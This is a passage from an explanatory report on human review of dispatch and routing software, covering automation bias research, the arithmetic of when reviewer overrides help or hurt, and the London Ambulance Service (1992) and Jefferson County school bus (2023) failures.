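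The next step is to compare outcomes for each reason separately. Comparing overridden jobs with accepted ones is misleading, since people tend to override on difficult days. The car-parts retailer's method of following a random half of the overrides and ignoring the others is better. Suppose an operator does this for a few months and finds that overrides about closed roads save 12 minutes each, while overrides from personal preference add 5. In a typical month, it has 40 closed-road overrides and 160 preference overrides.

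| Policy | Minutes saved a month, compared with always following the software |
|---|---|
| Allow every override | −320 |
| Allow none | 0 |
| Allow only those about closed roads | 480 |

The average override in this example adds 1.6 minutes, so banning all overrides would be better than the current policy. Keeping only the 40 that help would be much better still.

Random tests aren't suitable for every override, because no operator should run an experiment that means ignoring a safety warning or sending a driver to a gate it knows is locked. A narrower test limits the risk. In a pricing experiment with 32,000 products in 12 countries, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues blocked only the human price changes that an algorithm predicted would do worse than the others. This is safer for the business, but the result applies only to overrides that already looked weak.

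When an override is based on a fact, the operator can often test it without an experiment by entering the fact in the software and running it again. In the three-van example, this check supports an override for the 14-minute detour but not for a three-minute delay. The check works only if the other travel times are roughly right, so the operator should also time a few of the disputed routes on the road.

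Comparing outcomes can show what is lost when someone overrides the software for a colleague's sake, but not whether the override was right. If sparing drivers two hard rounds in a row adds ten minutes a day, a manager has to decide whether that is worth it. If it is, the software should include it as a rule so that it doesn't depend on which planner is on duty. Facts that keep coming up, such as a gate that is locked every morning, should be added to the software's map, preferably with a date for checking whether they are still true.

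## Why do people approve wrong recommendations?

Many operators have a person approve each of the software's recommendations to catch mistakes before they take effect, but in experiments people let many mistakes through. The main reason seems to be a lack of attention. Checking takes time away from other work, and people see little reason to check software that is usually right. Some people also approve a mistake because they don't know enough to recognise it.

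### Two kinds of error

A commission error happens when a person acts on wrong advice despite evidence against it. For example, a dispatcher approves the plan that sends van B to job 1, although a driver's message about the locked gate is on the next screen. An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the software didn't flag it. If van C breaks down and no alarm sounds, a dispatcher who relies on alarms may not notice that the van has stopped moving on the map.

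Researchers can measure omission errors by giving two groups the same problems and giving only one group software that fails to flag them. If the group with the software misses more of the problems, the software is the likely cause.

Commission errors are harder to measure, because a person who approves a wrong answer might have given the same answer alone. Researchers can ask people for an answer without advice, then show them the advice and ask again. Medical researchers call it a "negative consultation" when wrong advice turns a right answer into a wrong one.

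The rate at which people abandon a right answer for wrong advice depends heavily on which cases are counted. Suppose software is wrong in 20 cases out of 100. A dispatcher working alone gets 15 of those 20 right, but switches to the wrong answer in 5 of the 15 after seeing the advice. Those 5 are 5 percent of all cases, 25 percent of the wrong recommendations and 33 percent of the cases in which the advice could have turned a right answer into a wrong one.

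### The cockpit experiments

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the idea of automation bias in the 1990s, when aircraft computers were taking over tasks such as planning routes and detecting faults. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students on a simplified flight simulator. The students followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge went into the red. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and told them how to respond.

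Skitka warned the students that the aid could make mistakes but said the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

| Events | Right responses with the aid | Right responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that it failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
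| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid followed about 65 percent of its wrong instructions, and only one rejected all six. They also missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid.

The aid still helped overall. Students who used it got about 11 more events right where the aid was right and about 6 fewer where it was wrong. If they had behaved the same way with a worse aid, the benefit would have disappeared once the aid was wrong on about one event in five. This estimate is rough, partly because even a wrong response to an unannounced event counted as noticing it.

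The students thought the aid could be wrong. On average, they estimated it was right about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent. An operator who asks dispatchers how much they trust the software may therefore learn little about whether they check its recommendations.

Professional pilots made both kinds of error too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits and told some of them that they would have to account for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway. Some pilots also wrongly remembered seeing confirming signs. A dispatcher who says after an incident that they checked the map may sincerely believe it but be wrong, so a record of which screens they opened is better evidence.

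### Where the attention goes

In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research and attributed these errors mainly to problems of attention. When software monitors one task, people turn their attention to other tasks. They may also look at a reading that contradicts the software without taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both experts and beginners were susceptible, and that training and instructions could not prevent these errors.

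An experiment at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) supports the point about competing work. In *Traffic Flow Management Tools*, Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (2017) asked 16 volunteers to reroute aircraft around storms. In each scenario, a volunteer had four minutes to choose new routes for five flights while also reporting crowded airspace and answering messages. Each flight had six possible routes to compare on weather, congestion and delay. In most scenarios, the software recommended one or three of the six.

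Checking the alternatives was slow. The details of a recommended route appeared at once, but to see the details of any other route, the volunteers had to select it and wait three seconds. With one recommendation for each flight, checking all the other routes would have required 75 seconds of waiting, almost a third of the time available.

Poor recommendations did the most damage when the volunteers were busy. When they had fewer messages and reports to deal with, they had time to find better routes themselves. Woroch and colleagues tested novices rather than air traffic controllers, so the size of the effect could be different in a real control room. But the same problem would arise for any dispatcher who can approve a plan in one click but needs several screens to check it.

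More accurate software may also make people check less. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. The more accurate software can still be the better choice for an operator. If an improvement cuts the share of wrong recommendations from 5 percent to 1 percent, and the share of those that the reviewer catches falls from 60 percent to 30, the number of wrong recommendations that get through still falls from 8 to 2.8 out of every 400.

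### When experts change a right answer

Experienced specialists sometimes abandon a correct judgement after seeing wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 people who work in pathology, nearly all pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI system's estimates on the screen. An answer counted as right if it was on the correct side of 25 percent, the minimum for a type of DNA test.

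Of 560 judgements, 38 (about 7 percent) went from right to wrong after wrong advice, and 29 went from wrong to right after good advice. By this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good. But the experts' estimates became more accurate on average, with the typical error falling from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit. Whether the advice helped therefore depends on what matters more to the laboratory, a smaller average error or more estimates on the correct side of the 25 percent line. A dispatch service with a response target faces the same choice, because its estimates can become more accurate on average and still put more jobs on the wrong side of the target.

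The 7 percent figure could be misleading in either direction. It is a share of all judgements, including those where the AI was right, so when the AI was wrong, the experts must have given in more than 7 percent of the time. But some of them would probably have changed their answers after two weeks even without advice, and we don't know how many because no group repeated the task without the AI.

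The experts rarely accepted or rejected the AI's estimate outright. Their final answers were more like a weighted average:

$$F=(1-w)I+wA$$

Here $I$ is the person's own estimate, $A$ is the advice, $F$ is the final answer and $w$ is the weight the person gives the advice. The experts gave the advice a weight of about 0.44, nearly as much as they gave their own estimates. This pull towards a number someone has already seen is called anchoring.

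Anchoring can cause a bad dispatch decision even when the dispatcher doesn't defer to the software. Suppose a dispatcher thinks a repair will take 70 minutes and the software predicts 40. If the dispatcher gives the software's prediction a weight of 0.44, the revised estimate is about 57 minutes, and the dispatcher books the repair into a one-hour gap. If the first estimate was right, the technician will be ten minutes late for the next customer.

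### When a correction takes effort

Most dispatch screens make approval easier than correction. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this difference in an online experiment with 2,784 paid participants. Participants looked at tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and judged whether figures supposedly produced by an AI were correct. Half only had to mark wrong figures as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the right ones.

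Participants who had to enter the right figure whenever they objected to a recommendation rejected fewer of the wrong recommendations, but also fewer of the correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent compared with 66, though a fuller statistical analysis found no difference. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to object, whether or not they had a good reason.

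This could matter more in dispatch, where most recommendations are right. In the seven screens that Beck and colleagues scored, four figures were wrong, so a general reluctance to object worsened the results. If only one recommendation in a hundred is wrong, preventing a few needless changes may do more good than catching a few more errors. Requiring a reason for every override might therefore improve an operator's results, unless the missed errors are much more serious than the needless changes.

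Participants also caught some kinds of error far more often than others. They caught 82 percent of errors such as mixed-up digits and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 percent of figures that broke the rules for a valid figure, although those rules were at the bottom of each screen.

A dispatcher may spot an impossible house number but not notice that a plan breaks a complicated rule on drivers' hours. Checking more carefully wouldn't help a dispatcher who doesn't understand the rule. Software could check such rules and leave the dispatcher to look for problems that depend on local knowledge.

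Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so their experiment can't show how many errors the suggestions caused. Someone who misunderstood the rules might have chosen the same wrong figure without a suggestion.

### Are experts less susceptible?

People doing their own jobs may be less prone to automation bias than people doing an unfamiliar task online for a small payment. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, compared studies that had reached different conclusions. The four studies that found no automation bias all used experts on tasks like those in their work. Three others with experts on realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of bias than the rest. Five of the studies that found bias used online workers with no stake in the task. (The review counts nine studies with bias but describes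 ten, so its totals are approximate.)

Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that online workers lack a reason to check carefully. That is plausible, but Beck and colleagues offered half their participants the chance of a bonus for accuracy, and it made no meaningful difference. The bonus was only 75 pence and went to the top tenth, so a larger or more certain reward might have worked. Experts may also do better because they know more. Most studies that found bias asked people to predict an uncertain outcome, which is harder than checking a fact.

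Attitudes to AI may matter as well. Beck and colleagues had surveyed some participants a week earlier, and those who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate. But sceptics also rejected more correct figures, which would have mattered more in a task with fewer errors, so an operator shouldn't simply hire sceptics.

Military training may also protect against automation bias. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Both groups identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. The cadets were less prone to automation bias. But they were volunteers at a selective academy and differed from the public in more than training, so the comparison can't show that training was the cause.

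Experienced dispatchers probably catch more errors than online participants do. But they also answer phones and may approve hundreds of recommendations in a shift, while the pathologists judged 20 images and could concentrate on each. An operator therefore can't assume that either group's catch rate applies to its dispatchers and has to measure theirs.

### When review adds errors

A reviewer who correctly fixes every error they catch can still make a good system worse by overturning good recommendations. Suppose the software makes 400 recommendations in a shift and 1 percent of them are wrong. The reviewer catches 30 percent of the wrong ones and replaces them with good decisions, but also replaces 1 percent of the good ones with bad decisions. On average, the number of bad decisions per shift rises from 4 to about 7.

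The software makes 4 errors in the shift. The reviewer corrects 4 × 0.30 = 1.2 of them but adds 396 × 0.01 = 3.96 new ones, so review raises the total from 4 to about 6.8.

The reviewer seems careful, since 99 percent of the good recommendations get through. The trouble is that there are 99 good recommendations for every wrong one. Review reduces the number of errors only if

$$e\,c > (1-e)\,f$$

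where $e$ is the share of recommendations that are wrong, $c$ is the share of wrong ones that the reviewer catches and $f$ is the share of good ones that the reviewer overturns. The table changes one figure at a time.

| Change | Errors removed | Errors added | Total with review | Total without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 4 |
| Reviewer catches 80% of errors | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 4 |
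| Reviewer overturns only 0.2% of good recommendations | 1.2 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 5% of recommendations are wrong | 6.0 | 3.8 | 17.8 | 20 |

If only detection improved, the reviewer would have to catch 99 percent of the errors just to break even. At the original catch rate, review breaks even if the reviewer overturns about 0.3 percent of good recommendations, or one in 330. It also breaks even if about 3.2 percent of recommendations are wrong, which is one reason to send a reviewer only the doubtful cases.

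The result can also reverse depending on how much harm each error does. Suppose the wrong recommendations would send an ambulance to the wrong town, while a needless override sends the second-nearest ambulance instead of the nearest. Review then prevents more harm than it causes if the average error the reviewer removes would have done more than 3.3 times as much harm as the average error the reviewer adds (3.96 ÷ 1.2). This doesn't count the reviewer's time, which comes to more than two hours for 400 reviews at 20 seconds each.

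These figures are invented, but the pattern is plausible. The students in Skitka's study resisted only about 35 percent of wrong instructions, and in the Swedish ambulance trial, dispatchers' overrides probably lowered the share of right choices.

The compliance rate wouldn't reveal the problem, because the reviewer in the example approves 98.7 percent of recommendations and a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent. To tell them apart, the operator has to find out which recommendations were wrong.

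### Deciding before seeing the advice

Asking people for their own decision before showing them the software's recommendation is one of the better-supported remedies. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance on AI. Ziadeh and Knoche also report that people rely more on a recommendation if they see it before forming a view, and that forming a view first can make their decisions more accurate.

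Asking people for a first decision adds more than two hours of work to a shift of 400 recommendations if each decision takes 20 seconds. It may also make them stick to their own answer when the recommendation is better, which would probably have made results worse in the Swedish trial.

Making a decision before seeing the software's suggestion works better for some dispatch tasks than others. A call-taker can set a priority first, and a dispatcher can name the ambulance they would send. But nobody can work out the best routes for 50 vans in 20 seconds. For a large plan, the operator could first ask narrower questions, such as which roads are closed and which drivers can't work late, and then check the plan against the answers.

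Using the method on a random sample of decisions would cost less than using it on every decision. The operator could also compare the first and final answers in the sample to count how often wrong advice overturned a right decision and how often good advice corrected a wrong one.

### Showing confidence and giving explanations

A confidence display can help people decide which recommendations to check, but its form matters. Woroch and colleagues cite an experiment by Sorkin and colleagues in which people used alerts better when labels such as "possible" and "likely" showed how probable the event was. In the Swedish trial, however, the colour that showed the model's confidence made almost no difference to how often dispatchers followed its recommendations.

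Telling people exactly how reliable software is can lead them to make worse decisions. Woroch and colleagues describe a study by Wiegmann in which some people who learned that software was 80 percent reliable agreed with it about 80 percent of the time. Suppose a dispatcher uses such software to choose between two ambulances. Always following it will produce the right choice 80 percent of the time, and disagreeing with it helps only if the dispatcher can tell which recommendations are wrong. A dispatcher who follows it in a random 80 percent of cases and picks the other ambulance in the rest will be right in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of cases.

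Telling people when the software fails may be more useful. In the FAA experiment, half of the volunteers learned which combinations of algorithm and flight direction produced good recommendations. They did better than the others only when the workload was high, because they knew where to spend their limited time. For a delivery company, the equivalent might be a warning that travel times are unreliable near a stadium on match days.

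How the volunteers learned this seems to have mattered less. Woroch and Zingale (2019), in *Traffic Flow Management (TFM) Tools*, gave eight more novices slides to read instead of interactive training and found no evidence that interactive training improved performance in the main task. But each group had only eight people, so a moderate benefit could easily have gone undetected.

Explanations have mixed effects on over-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* notes that they can increase it, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. The pathologists had explanations, including pictures of the cells the AI had detected, but wrong advice still led them to change some correct judgements.

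An explanation should therefore include something the dispatcher can check. "Van B, six minutes by Mill Lane" lets a dispatcher who knows the lane is shut see the mistake at once. A list of the factors the software weighed may make the plan look well founded without making that mistake any easier to notice.

### Training people and adding a second reviewer

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This makes sense if attention is the cause. Someone looking at a recommendation can remember to question it, but nothing prompts them to look for a problem that the software hasn't flagged. Scheduled checks, such as looking over the whole map every ten minutes, might provide that prompt, but an operator would have to test them.

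Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss unflagged problems and to follow wrong instructions. Two people at the same screen don't work independently, since each can assume that the other is checking. If they did, and each caught 30 percent of errors, they would together catch 51 percent. Two reviewers who could each overturn a decision might also make more needless changes.

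### Planting errors and allowing more time

An operator can mix known errors into the recommendations and see whether reviewers catch them. Beck and colleagues propose doing this throughout a task but didn't test the idea. In their experiment, the first three suggestions were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others, and this had no clear effect on how well people judged the later ones. This is only weak evidence against planting errors, because participants who didn't notice the early mistakes had no reason to become more careful. Reviewers might learn more if they were told about each planted error they missed.

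Planted errors are more promising as a way to measure how many errors reviewers catch. If the true catch rate is about 30 percent, an operator needs roughly 80 planted errors to estimate it within 10 percentage points, which takes 40 shifts at two per shift. The planted errors should resemble real ones, since people who catch 82 percent of mixed-up digits may catch far fewer broken rules. If a reviewer approves a planted error, the system has to cancel it before a crew sets off. The operator should also count how many good recommendations reviewers overturn in the same period, because people who expect planted errors may start to see errors that aren't there.

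More time helps, but not reliably. The pathologists had a 10-second countdown for half of the images. After wrong advice, they abandoned 19 correct judgements with the countdown and 19 without it. In those cases, their final estimates were off by 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. They also gave the AI's estimate more weight under time pressure. With so few cases, the study could have missed a real difference in how often the errors happened.

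In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants who spent longer on the task caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. They chose their own pace, so the difference may come from the kind of person who works slowly rather than from the extra time. The FAA experiment is better evidence that a lighter workload helps, because the researchers set the workload and the volunteers could use the extra time to look at other routes.

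An operator can give reviewers more time by asking them to approve fewer decisions. With 400 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, a reviewer has at most 72 seconds for each, including any time spent on the telephone. With 100, the limit rises to almost five minutes, but the software would have to decide the other 300 alone.

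## What happens when software dispatches alone and fails?

When software dispatches alone, there is no person who might approve a bad recommendation, but someone still has to take over when it fails. Taking over is hard for people who have spent months watching the software work. It can also be hard for staff who dispatched by hand the day before, if the switch to automation took away the information and equipment they relied on. This happened to the London Ambulance Service in October 1992, and a school district in Kentucky had similar trouble with its buses in August 2023.

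### The work that automation leaves to people

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers who automate most of a job leave people to handle the cases that were too unusual or difficult to program, and to watch the software in case it goes wrong. Because the software does the routine work, people no longer get the practice that would prepare them for the difficult cases. Bainbridge concluded that they need more training than before.

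A dispatcher who sends 200 ambulances a week learns which crews leave quickly and which roads flood. If software takes over all but ten of those jobs, the ten will probably be the hardest, and the dispatcher will handle them with a twentieth of the practice. If the software then fails, the dispatcher will immediately have to handle all 200 jobs a week again.

People who only supervise a system are also slower to notice that it has failed and worse at taking over, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. This is partly because their skills fade over months and partly because they can lose track of the current situation within minutes. A dispatcher who has just sent van B to job 1 knows where it is, while one who watched the software send 30 vans has to look it up. Practice helps with fading skills, but a dispatcher who has lost track needs an up-to-date picture of the fleet that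 is still available when the software fails.

*Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) reviews 52 papers on how people work with automation. It reports that people lose their knowledge of a process when software runs it, and that people who are doing several things at once take longer to resume control. But most of this research concerns tasks such as flying, often in emergencies, so Vu and colleagues doubt that all of it applies to office work. Control room work is somewhere in between, because dispatchers work at screens like office staff but may have only seconds to react.

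### More automation, worse recovery

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if the software did more of one function, or if it also took over a later function in the sequence from gathering information to carrying out a decision. For each experiment, they ranked the systems by automation and by performance and measured how well the rankings agreed. Without ties, the measure is

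$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

where $n$ is the number of systems, $C$ is the number of pairs in which the more automated system did better and $D$ is the number in which it did worse. With three systems there are three pairs. If the more automated system does better in two pairs and worse in one, $\tau$ is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. It is 1 if more automation always helps and −1 if it always hurts.

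| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation tended to improve routine performance but worsen recovery from failures. The workload result narrowly missed statistical significance. They found no middle level that gave people the benefits without worsening recovery, which counts against the common advice to choose a medium degree of automation.

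Recovery from failures worsened most sharply when software went from analysing information to selecting an action. In six experiments that compared these two kinds of system, the average $\tau$ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people stay aware of a situation by choosing what to do about it. It is therefore safer for software to show travel times and let the dispatcher pick a van. Software that recommends a van is already selecting an action, even though a person makes the final choice, so requiring a person's approval may not keep them ready to take over.

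The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. It matches the average of only two of the six experiments, and the other four don't seem to have measured recovery. The ranking method also ignores the size of each effect, so an operator can't tell from the results whether a recovery will take two minutes longer or twenty. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments.

Because failures are rare, whether automation reduces waiting overall depends on how much waiting each failure adds. Suppose automation saves a fleet's customers 10 hours of waiting a day but fails one day in 100. On the 99 days it works, it saves 990 hours. If practised staff take over when it fails, the failure might add 200 hours, leaving a net saving of 790. If unpractised staff take over and the failure adds 1,200 hours, customers would wait 210 hours more in total than they would have without the software.

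### Does the trade-off hold outside the laboratory?

An experiment with a simulated weapons system supports leaving people a real decision. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), participants responded faster on a monitoring task when the computer found and identified the target but let them decide whether to fire than when the computer did everything.

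Research on driving suggests that what people do with their free attention also matters. The review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) found that drivers of automated cars who turned to other tasks were less aware of their situation than manual drivers. A dispatcher whose software is working will usually have other tasks, since one reason to buy it is to spend less time on dispatch. The driving evidence is mixed, however. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, note that earlier studies disagreed about whether partial automation changes drivers' workload.

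Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces at all. They argue that complex systems are fundamentally different from simple ones and essentially unpredictable, so researchers should draw design principles from studies of real settings. Christopher Wickens, one of Onnasch's co-authors, defends the trade-off model in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), arguing that adjusting it can address some of the doubts about its use in design.

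The experiments are a good reason to expect slower recovery when a more automated dispatch system fails, but an operator can find out how much slower only by testing its own control room. The failures in London and Kentucky also had causes that no laboratory experiment included.

### London's plan to do without allocators

In the early 1990s, the London Ambulance Service received 2,000 to 2,500 calls a day and dispatched on paper. A call-taker filled in a form and found the address in a map book. A conveyor belt carried the form across the room, and an allocator for that part of London chose an ambulance, using a box of slips that recorded each vehicle's status. The whole process was supposed to take no more than three minutes.

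Managers wanted to replace this with a system in which a computer chose the ambulance for most calls. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) describes what happened. The authority was responsible for the ambulance service, but the inquiry's three members came from outside it. If the computer found an ambulance within 11 minutes of the patient, the call-taker could accept its choice and send it. A specialist allocator stepped in only when no ambulance was that close. The system was nominally decision support because the call-taker had to accept the choice, but in practice the computer decided every ordinary case.

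No other British emergency service had automated dispatch so fully. The service contracted for the software in August 1991 and wanted the whole system running by 8 January 1992. Consultants had advised allowing 19 months for a ready-made package and much longer for a new system. Managers chose a new system from a small software company with no experience of emergency dispatch.

The company missed the January date, so the service introduced the system in pieces. By autumn, staff were taking calls on the computer and printing each one. Allocators worked beside radio operators, corrected vehicle records by hand and overrode bad suggestions. The system had many faults, but staff could work around them. For a time, an error in a formula made it lose track of every 53rd vehicle. It also coped badly when crews took a different ambulance from the one it had assigned, which they often did.

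### 26 October 1992

At 7 a.m. on 26 October, managers switched to the full system. They stopped using paper and the boxes of slips, rearranged the control room and separated allocators from radio operators. Staff who had worked in three divisions now covered the whole of London. They could use only the computer's choices and were told to use voice radio as little as possible. The service knew of 81 unresolved faults, two of which it had classed as severe.

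The failure built up over the day:

1. The computer had wrong positions or statuses for some ambulances, because of radio blackspots, faulty equipment and buttons that crews had missed or pressed in the wrong order. While the morning was quiet, staff coped.
2. As calls increased, the computer sent the wrong ambulance to some patients and several ambulances to others.
3. Errors hid ambulances that were actually free. The computer had to search farther away, which also made its calculations slower.
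4. It put incidents that already had an ambulance back on the waiting list. It also produced exception messages, which are warnings that a person has to resolve. Unresolved messages generated more messages, and the growing queue slowed the computer further.
5. Messages scrolled off the screen before anyone dealt with them. At one point, staff cleared the queue to speed things up, which probably left more patients without an ambulance.
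6. People who were still waiting rang again. There were too few call-takers, and the average time before someone answered peaked at about ten minutes.
7. Frustrated crews pressed the wrong buttons or took other vehicles, so the computer's records became even less accurate.

Most of the extra calls came from people asking where their ambulance was, or reporting an incident that the system didn't recognise as a duplicate. Demand did not cause the overload, since the service carried fewer patients on both 26 and 27 October than its daily average for the month.

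The staff failed to recover because they had lost the means to allocate ambulances themselves. The slips that showed each vehicle's status were gone, and so was the colleague at the next desk who could radio a crew to check. Bainbridge's point about lost practice doesn't explain the failure, since staff had been allocating ambulances until the day before. Any skills that had faded were for the new system, because much of the training had taken place long before staff needed it.

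### Why a small error rate can run away

A simple model shows how the same faults could be tolerable one week and disastrous the next. Let $B_t$ be the number of wrong vehicle records at the start of hour $t$. Each hour, $n$ new errors appear, staff correct up to $c$, and each existing error causes $k$ more through wrong allocations and confused crews:

$$B_{t+1}=B_t+n+kB_t-c$$

Suppose 30 new errors appear every hour and each uncorrected error causes another 0.2 an hour. If staff can correct 40 an hour, they clear every error as it appears. If new working arrangements cut that to 25, the backlog at the end of each of the first six hours is 5, 11, 18, 27, 37 and 50. Without the knock-on errors, it would be 30 after six hours.

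In an invented example, 30 new errors appear each hour, plus 0.2 for every record already wrong, and staff can correct at most 40 an hour. With 50 wrong records, 30 + 0.2 × 50 = 40 errors appear each hour, so staff can only keep pace. With more than 50, the backlog grows even after the operator restores the old arrangements. Restoring them after six hours might not be enough, so an operator should switch to its fallback early, while staff can still catch up.

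London went back to a partly manual system on the afternoon of 27 October. Staff took calls on the computer and printed them, then contacted the nearest ambulance station to find a vehicle. The service also added call-takers. This arrangement worked reasonably well for a week.

Shortly after 2 a.m. on 4 November, the computer locked up. About three weeks earlier, a programmer had left in some code that used up a little memory each time an ambulance was sent, until the computer ran out. The standby computer should have taken over but didn't, because the company had set it up for the paperless system and nobody had tested it with the printers. Staff listened to recordings of the calls to make sure they had missed none, then switched to paper and telephones.

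This total breakdown did far less harm than the failure on 26 October, when the computer kept running and issuing plausible instructions. The quiet night helped, but staff could also see at once that the computer had failed, and they had a manual method they had been using in part all week.

The number of people harmed by the October failure is uncertain. *Safety failure* reports a widely held belief that the London breakdowns caused about 20 deaths, but the inquiry stated that no coroner's court had found that a late ambulance caused a death. The figure of 20 is not established, though delays may still have caused deaths, since a coroner may be unable to tell whether a faster ambulance would have saved someone.

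### Fewer buses for Jefferson County

Jefferson County Public Schools, the district that includes Louisville, Kentucky, had about 93,000 pupils and too few bus drivers. In 2021, it hired AlphaRoute, a routing company, to find school start times and bus routes that would need fewer drivers. If schools start at different times, one bus can serve several of them in a morning. The district had been using 770 routes, and AlphaRoute's final plan needed 567 buses.

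The software planned for a whole school year rather than dispatching minute by minute, and the school board approved the new starting times. But district staff said they didn't have time to check every route before term, so most of the software's choices took effect without a real review.

Prismatic Services' *An Assessment of the Transportation Program*, an independent audit that the district commissioned, traces many of the problems to the instructions behind the plan. The district had asked for greater efficiency that would also give pupils less crowded buses, shorter rides and, for older pupils, later starts. AlphaRoute's notes put cutting the number of buses first. They also replaced several of the district's time allowances:

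| Allowance | District's answer | AlphaRoute's note |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each stop | "60?" seconds | 30 seconds |
| Time for each pupil to get on or off | "10?" seconds | 5 seconds |
| Arrival before the school bell | "15-20?" minutes | 5 minutes |

For a bus with 15 stops and 45 pupils, the district's figures allow 15 × 60 + 45 × 10 = 1,350 seconds for boarding, or 22.5 minutes. AlphaRoute's figures allow 11.25 minutes. If the district was right, the bus would fall more than 11 minutes behind on each run, and almost 34 minutes after three. The question marks suggest that the district didn't know the right figures either. Timing a few dozen stops would have settled the question.

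Nobody gave the software good figures for how many pupils rode the buses. The district counted riders only once a year, and one of its leaders told the auditors that the district relied on "gut feeling". If a plan reserves a seat for every eligible pupil but many of them walk or get a lift, buses run half-empty. Another district assigned up to 150 high school pupils to one bus because it knew from past counts that only a fraction would turn up.

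### What the local planners knew

The district's nine bus depots each had a coordinator who planned routes. The transport department had more than 100 years of combined experience, but the district's leaders largely left it out of the planning. They refused its director's request to join. Some staff told the auditors that the department lacked experience or wouldn't be objective.

When the coordinators finally saw the routes in mid-July, they quickly found pupils with no bus, runs that were too long and drivers assigned to areas they didn't know. They also knew which neighbouring schools should start at the same time to share buses, and which should start at different times to avoid congestion.

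The coordinators had little time to fix any of this. In a normal year, they began work on routes in April and finished in July. In 2023, the district expected AlphaRoute's ordinary routes in March but received a first version on 10 July and a final one around 17 July. Term began on 9 August. They worked 35 days in a row, editing routes mostly by hand and using ordinary map apps to guess how much time an extra stop would add. Most morning routes no longer matched the afternoon ones, so a coordinator who added a pupil to a morning bus often couldn't tell which depot ran that pupil's bus home.

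Drivers also had trouble with their new route sheets, which ran to more than 30 pages, up from about 12, and sometimes left out the way from the depot to the first stop.

Several days before term, the district's leaders had a list of more than 70 schools where they expected buses to arrive 20 to 30 minutes late, but they went ahead anyway.

### The first day of school

Lateness grew through the morning as delays on one run carried over to the next. The auditors used satellite tracking data to count arrivals at each school starting time. These are the figures for the three main ones:

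| School starts | Arrivals on time | Late arrivals | Share late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:40 | 302 | 243 | 45% |
| 8:40 | 166 | 477 | 74% |
| 9:40 | 73 | 367 | 83% |

The district hadn't set up its tracking system properly, so some of these recorded late arrivals may be errors, and there is no comparable count for the first day of an earlier year. But the afternoon's events leave little doubt that the plan failed. *A District's Bus 'Disaster' Highlights a Nationwide Driver Shortage* (Blad, 2023) reported that the last pupil got home at 10 p.m. and that the district cancelled six days of classes. Families went for hours without knowing where their children were, according to Louisville Public Media's *JCPS 'transportation disaster' brings panic* (2023).

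AlphaRoute blamed about 5,000 stops added to the system after it delivered its plan. On some of those routes, nobody had updated the travel times or delayed the bus's later runs. This is the blocked-gate problem on a much larger scale, because every added stop could affect the next two or three schools, and a person editing one route by hand wouldn't see that effect.

But most of the new stops were probably necessary. Prismatic's estimates of how many the district had to add for pupils missing from the plan, daycare centres, unsafe crossings and other errors add up to 5,018, almost exactly the number of added stops. Some categories may overlap, and neither AlphaRoute nor the district could say why each stop was added, so the close match may be partly luck. Still, the two explanations are compatible, because the plan left out stops that pupils needed and adding them by hand made it unworkable.

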